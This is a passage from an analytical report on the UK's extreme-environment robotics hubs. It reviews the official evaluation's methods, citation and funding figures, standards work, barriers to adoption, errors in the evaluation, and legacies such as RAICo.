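People are less able to rescue a robot in space than one on Earth, so one of FAIR-SPACE's five research themes was systems engineering, which Technopolis and Ipsos MORI describe as new software methods for "reliable, secure, and resilient" autonomous robots. The evaluators credit the hub with laying "a foundation of standards" for the sector but do not name any. The hub's directory entry lists the software for approaching and grasping objects in orbit at TRL 4 to 5, based on simulators and physical test rigs.

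A case study of a robot that grasps space debris shows why the physical rigs matter. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), who summarise it in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, do not connect it to FAIR-SPACE, but the task is close to the hub's own satellite-grasping demonstration. The researchers wrote 20 requirements for an existing system, such as choosing a good place to grip and avoiding a collision. They checked these with proofs and monitors, then deliberately introduced faults. The monitors could detect the faults, but some requirements that had appeared to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

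The same report, from a 2024 workshop, concludes that assurance for autonomous systems "remains unresolved" and attributes part of the difficulty to the kind of software involved. Explicit rules are often easier to understand and verify, while machine learning usually works better on large, complicated problems. The hub-funded proofs mostly concern rules, but robots also need to recognise objects in camera images, where machine learning is most useful and proof is hardest. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), which draws partly on RAIN's research, therefore offers separate "recipes" for particular parts of a system.

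### NCNR's human in the loop

NCNR's approach was to share control between a person and an AI system. This avoids having to prove that the software can handle everything alone, but it also makes safety depend on the operator. The hub's directory entry acknowledges this and calls for rigorous tests of how well people can control remote equipment.

Distance is the main problem. The hub's entry cites limited bandwidth and the operator's limited view of the scene as reasons to give the robot more autonomy, but these limits may also keep the operator from noticing a mistake in time. A good interface can help, and Technopolis and Ipsos MORI report that Bristol Robotics Laboratory was developing one with its intended users. Neither they nor UKRI give figures for operators' errors or for how quickly operators corrected the robot.

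Shared control could still weaken the uncertainty loop, because a site may accept a supervised robot before an independent one, and the supervised hours would provide data. Those hours would not count fully towards the 30,000 in the earlier calculation, since the operator may have prevented failures that the robot would have had alone. A useful record would therefore include each time the operator stepped in and what the robot was about to do.

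### Standards committees

Members of the hubs also helped write standards. Technopolis and Ipsos MORI report that three of the four hubs belonged to two committees of the British Standards Institution, one on robotics and a subcommittee on the ethics of robots and autonomous systems. The same three belonged to two committees of the IEEE, the international engineering association, on the transparency of autonomous systems (P7001) and on fail-safe design (P7009). The evaluators do not name the three hubs.

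The two IEEE projects have since produced the transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, and the fail-safe standard, IEEE 7009-2024, which came out two years after the programme ended. Benjumea and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a further group, P7009.1, was working on how to manage safety and intervene when an autonomous system behaves abnormally.

The evaluators present the hubs' committee memberships only as "signals" of influence on policy. Showing that a hub influenced a committee's text would require drafts, comments or minutes that trace a clause to the hub's members, and the evaluators cite none.

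P7009 addresses a subject close to a problem that the hubs' research left open. Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping does not always make a robot safe, since it may stop beside a hazard. The rover in the waste store had to keep moving until it reached the door. If a robot with this rule also had to stop for obstacles, it could meet one while leaving an area of intense radiation and be unable to obey both rules. Verifying each rule separately would not reveal the conflict. The designers would have to decide which danger takes priority and how the robot should recover, then verify the two rules together.

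## What the official evaluation measured

Technopolis and Ipsos MORI counted the hubs' papers, partners and grants, and surveyed companies about their spending and progress. They did not measure how safely the hubs' robots worked or how much people used them. Their evaluation provides good evidence that the hubs produced a lot of well-cited research, but much less evidence about whether that research made dangerous work safer.

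### Surveys, interviews and a control group

The evaluators designed the study in 2018 and reported in 2019, 2020 and 2023. They surveyed applicants for funding in late 2018, again around the end of 2019, and finally between December 2022 and February 2023. They also interviewed ten people in the final phase, analysed publications and patents, and wrote 20 case studies, one on each hub and 16 on company projects. To assess the hubs' output, they relied heavily on ResearchFish, a database in which grant holders report their own results. UKRI's web page for the document, *Evaluation report*, lists an update on 3 July 2025 but does not explain what changed.

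The evaluators used unsuccessful applicants as a control group. They estimated the programme's effect by subtracting the change among unsuccessful applicants from the change among successful ones. For example, in one version of the sample, successful companies' average annual turnover from robotics in extreme environments fell from £3.6 million to £2.7 million, while unsuccessful companies' turnover fell from £3.1 million to £2.3 million. The estimated effect was therefore −£0.1 million, or practically nothing.

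This method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. That is doubtful because the funders chose proposals on quality, not at random. Successful applicants were also more likely to have registered patents or other intellectual property before they applied, so they may already have been stronger companies. The result also depends on the sample. Among companies that answered all three surveys, the estimated effect on turnover was +£1.2 million, but this group had only 11 successful and four unsuccessful applicants.

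The survey's final wave is nearly useless for assessing the hubs. Only seven successful hub applicants answered it, along with seven unsuccessful ones. Even if all seven had agreed on something and were a random sample, the true level of agreement among hub applicants could have been as low as 65% at the usual 95% confidence level. The respondents were also all from businesses, because the evaluators had dropped academics and outside end users after few replied to earlier waves. This excluded the university researchers who ran the hubs.

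The interviews do not fill this gap. Five of the ten interviewees worked for EPSRC, Innovate UK or the UK Space Agency, all of which had funded the programme, and none worked for the nuclear regulator. Most of the findings on the hubs therefore come from ResearchFish and the case studies, and there was no control group.

The evaluators also had no project-level data on the hubs' technology readiness. They could estimate average progress for the company projects, but for the hubs they could only give examples, such as CARMA's rise to TRL 7. They recommended that future hubs keep a list of their technologies to make tracking possible.

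### Publications and citations

The hubs reported 1,334 publications in ResearchFish. After removing duplicates, the evaluators matched 722 of them to records in Web of Science, a large database of research papers. They suggest that some of the rest had not gone through peer review. Duplicates and conference papers that the database does not cover could also explain part of the gap.

They then calculated the papers' "category-normalised citation impact". This divides the number of citations a paper has received by the world average for papers from the same field and year, so a score of 1 is average. The hubs' papers scored 2.32, compared with 1.42 for UK papers on robotics in extreme environments and a world average of 1.12 for that subject.

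The hubs' papers clearly attracted a lot of attention, but the comparison with other UK work is not like for like. The evaluators found the UK papers by searching for keywords about robotics in extreme environments. Only 125 of the hubs' 722 papers matched the same search, while 501 matched a broader search for robotics. A fairer test would compare those 125 papers with the UK average, or all 722 with UK robotics papers. The evaluators report neither comparison. A few very highly cited papers can also raise this kind of average.

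It is also hard to tell how much of this success the hubs caused. They recruited established research groups, whose papers might have done well anyway. The evaluators argue that the programme helped Britain keep its strong position in the field, but in their data the UK's citation impact fell from 1.58 in 2019 to 1.16 in 2022. The number of UK papers fell from a peak of 245 in 2021 to 196 in 2022.

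Citations do not measure safety or use. Researchers cite a paper because it is relevant to their own, and a paper about a robot that failed can be as relevant as one about a robot that worked. To assess safety, the evaluators would have needed the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation, or how often operators had to step in. To assess use, they would have needed the hours the robots spent in service and the number of times a robot saved a worker from entering a hazardous area. They report none of these figures for the hubs. They write that there was "no concrete evidence at this stage" of benefits to society, the most important of which was safer work, and they expected these benefits only once organisations had adopted the technology.

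### Partners and money

The hubs' results in ResearchFish look like this:

| Hub | Publications | Collaborations | Further funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIN | 408 | 28 | £25.8m |
| NCNR | 394 | 19 | £29.0m |
| ORCA | 362 | 80 | £29.1m |
| FAIR-SPACE | 170 | 41 | £26.2m |
| Total | 1,334 | 168 | £110.1m |

Of the 168 collaborations, 51% began in 2017 or earlier. The evaluators treat all of these as older than the programme, which slightly overstates the number because the hubs started in late 2017. Four of NCNR's collaborations, for instance, were for projects that began at the same time as the hub. Still, many of the partnerships clearly existed already, and the evaluators found that this helped because partners who knew each other could start work quickly.

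The hubs recorded no outcome for 41% of the collaborations. It is unclear whether nothing came of them or researchers left the entries incomplete. The number of collaborations is also a poor guide to their value. NCNR had the fewest, but Toshiba and the robot maker KUKA put more money into its work, and Sellafield commissioned it to develop robots that cut and sort contaminated waste.

Technopolis and Ipsos MORI conclude that industry's involvement was limited in practice, except at "the one Nuclear Hub". They do not say whether they mean RAIN or NCNR. Their summary praises the tests of an autonomous vehicle at Sellafield, which suggests RAIN, but their evidence of lasting partnerships is stronger for NCNR.

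Each hub had its own difficulties. ORCA's potential partners were never sure what to invest in, and small companies could not afford to keep funding research that would take longer than the hub's three years. FAIR-SPACE's project manager became seriously ill and was not replaced, which set back the hub's work with industry until a new director arrived in 2019. Nuvia, which was supposed to sell RAIN's CARMA robot, stopped working with the hub and was concerned that the University of Manchester had created a spin-out company to compete with it.

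The funders could have done more to prevent this. In 2019 the evaluators found that the funders had made only limited checks on how far industry was really involved in the hubs. The contracts also seemed to contain nothing that let UKRI require a hub to change direction.

The hubs were good at winning more research money, but about 98% of their £110.1 million in further funding came from public sources and only roughly £2 million from other sources. The total excludes what partners had pledged at the start. This split suggests that few companies were ready to pay for the next stage of the work.

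The evaluation also includes a much larger figure for private investment, just over £1 billion in equity raised by successful applicants since 2018. Companies that had applied through the hubs raised only £34.3 million of this, about 3%, while Astroscale, a space-debris firm from another strand, raised £253 million. The evaluation cannot show whether the hubs were worth their cost, partly because the government had never estimated what value for money to expect from the programme.

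### Barriers to adoption

In the first two surveys, the evaluators asked businesses that use robots in extreme environments, or might do so, how ready they were to use them more. The businesses scored themselves from 0 (not at all ready) to 10 (completely ready) in five areas:

| Area | Late 2018 | Winter 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness of the technology | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Workforce skills | 5.4 | 5.5 |
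| Capital investment | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Supply chain | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Standards and certification | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Standards and certification came last in both surveys. The small rise between them means little, because each survey had fewer than 50 respondents and the two groups were mostly different businesses. The figures stop in January 2020, well before the hubs finished, so they cannot show whether the hubs' work on standards made companies feel any readier.

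When the evaluators asked about barriers in the second survey, 26% of businesses named capital investment, 21% the readiness of the technology, 21% their customers' attitudes and 19% safety. With 43 respondents, the gap between capital investment and safety is about three businesses, which is too small to show that capital investment is the bigger barrier.

The two problems are also connected. In their later interviews and reading, the evaluators found little agreement on how to certify autonomous robots, especially ones that use machine learning. Regulators want evidence of safe operation, and so do insurers and investors before they offer affordable terms. Uncertainty about safety therefore makes a robot more expensive as well as harder to approve, and the developer has to pay for the testing that would reduce that uncertainty. A developer can start earning money sooner by selling a robot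 with restricted autonomy and adding more later, as some companies in the programme did.

Nuclear site owners also prefer methods with a long record, and it can be hard to fit robots into old buildings designed for people and earlier machines. Before sending a robot in, a site has to plan how to dispose of it. Even a robot that works well may have only a few customers. The programme's biggest commercial success was Wootzano, which in 2021 announced a deal worth more than £300 million to supply fruit-packing robots.

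The evaluators recommended bringing researchers closer to regulators and users, including through demonstrations in real conditions and "regulatory sandboxes", where developers test a product under a regulator's supervision. This makes sense because the missing evidence is about how robots perform in real use.

### Errors in the evaluation

Several of the evaluation's figures conflict with each other:

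| Subject | What the evaluators state | The conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in publications since the interim report | 337% | A rise from 395 to 1,334 is 238% |
| Hubs' further funding | £118m in the text | £110.1m in the table, which matches the sum for the four hubs |
| Number of case studies | 16 in the summary | 20 in the methods and appendix |
| Programme's effect on exports as a share of turnover | −5 percentage points | A rise of 9 points minus a rise of 23 points is −14 |
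| Hubs' patent applications | Three, all from FAIR-SPACE | Two more from ORCA, in its case study |

The patent counts probably conflict because they come from different sources. The evaluators took the FAIR-SPACE figure from ResearchFish, while ORCA's case study attributes two applications to the hub's industry partners, who may have filed them without the hub recording them. If both accounts are right, the total is at least five.

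The worst error is confusing NCNR with the American reactor centre that shares its initials. Someone seems to have searched for the initials and copied in the wrong centre's news, and nobody who knew the hub caught it.

None of these mistakes changes the main findings. The hubs' publication and funding totals add up, and the evaluators' most negative conclusions, on adoption and turnover, do not depend on the faulty figures. But the NCNR error is a reason to check any claim that appears only in a case study.

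### What outlasted the funding

UKRI now lists the programme as complete, with no future activity. Its clearest legacy is the Robotics and AI Collaboration (RAICo) in Cumbria, which develops robots for nuclear decommissioning and fusion. In one case study, Technopolis and Ipsos MORI trace RAICo to RAIN's work with Sellafield. In another, they trace it to LONG-OPS, a £12 million British-Japanese project on long robotic arms. Both accounts could be true, since the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) took part in both RAIN's work and LONG-OPS.

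RAICo's main site, RAICo1 in Whitehaven, opened in 2022. It has gloveboxes and water tanks like those at Sellafield, so engineers can test robots without entering a nuclear site. According to *RAICo*, a UKAEA web page from that period, the first programme was due to run from April 2022 to March 2025.

The collaboration was still running in September 2025, when Wired-Gov's *Nuclear industry shares experience in robotics innovation* (2025) reported a recent visit by a health innovation body to learn about its robots. UKAEA's *RAICo showcases ‘the art of the possible’* names four members: UKAEA, Sellafield, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority and the University of Manchester. UKAEA's current *RAICo* page adds a fifth, AWE Nuclear Security Technologies.

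RAICo1 gained a new planning room in August 2026. Up to ten people can stand inside a 360-degree digital model of a building and watch live images from robots on site, according to World Nuclear News' *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (2026). The article forecasts that the room will cut workers' time in hazardous areas by "up to 40%".

A month later, six engineers, including former RAIN leader Barry Lennox, won a Royal Academy of Engineering award for their work on RAICo and Cradle, a partnership between Manchester and the engineering company Amentum. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Robotics and AI team transforming hazardous industries win prestigious Royal Academy award* quotes the academy's estimate that the work had saved Sellafield and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority around £20 million. It also quotes a projected future value of £500 million.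 The article does not explain either calculation, and the savings cover years of work after RAIN ended, so they do not measure what the hub achieved.

The evaluators also credit RAIN with persuading Sellafield to appoint a head of robotics, and the company still had one in August 2026. The appointment may matter more in the long run than any single robot, because a site needs someone with the authority to buy robots and the knowledge to choose them.

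The other hubs have fewer results to show. ORCA had produced one spin-out company by 2023 and was preparing three more, while many of FAIR-SPACE's collaborations ended with its funding. The government has since turned to adoption, where the evaluators found the least progress. In October 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Brits to benefit from faster recovery from surgeries and better harvests* (2026) announced a different kind of hub, to help businesses and public services start using robots.
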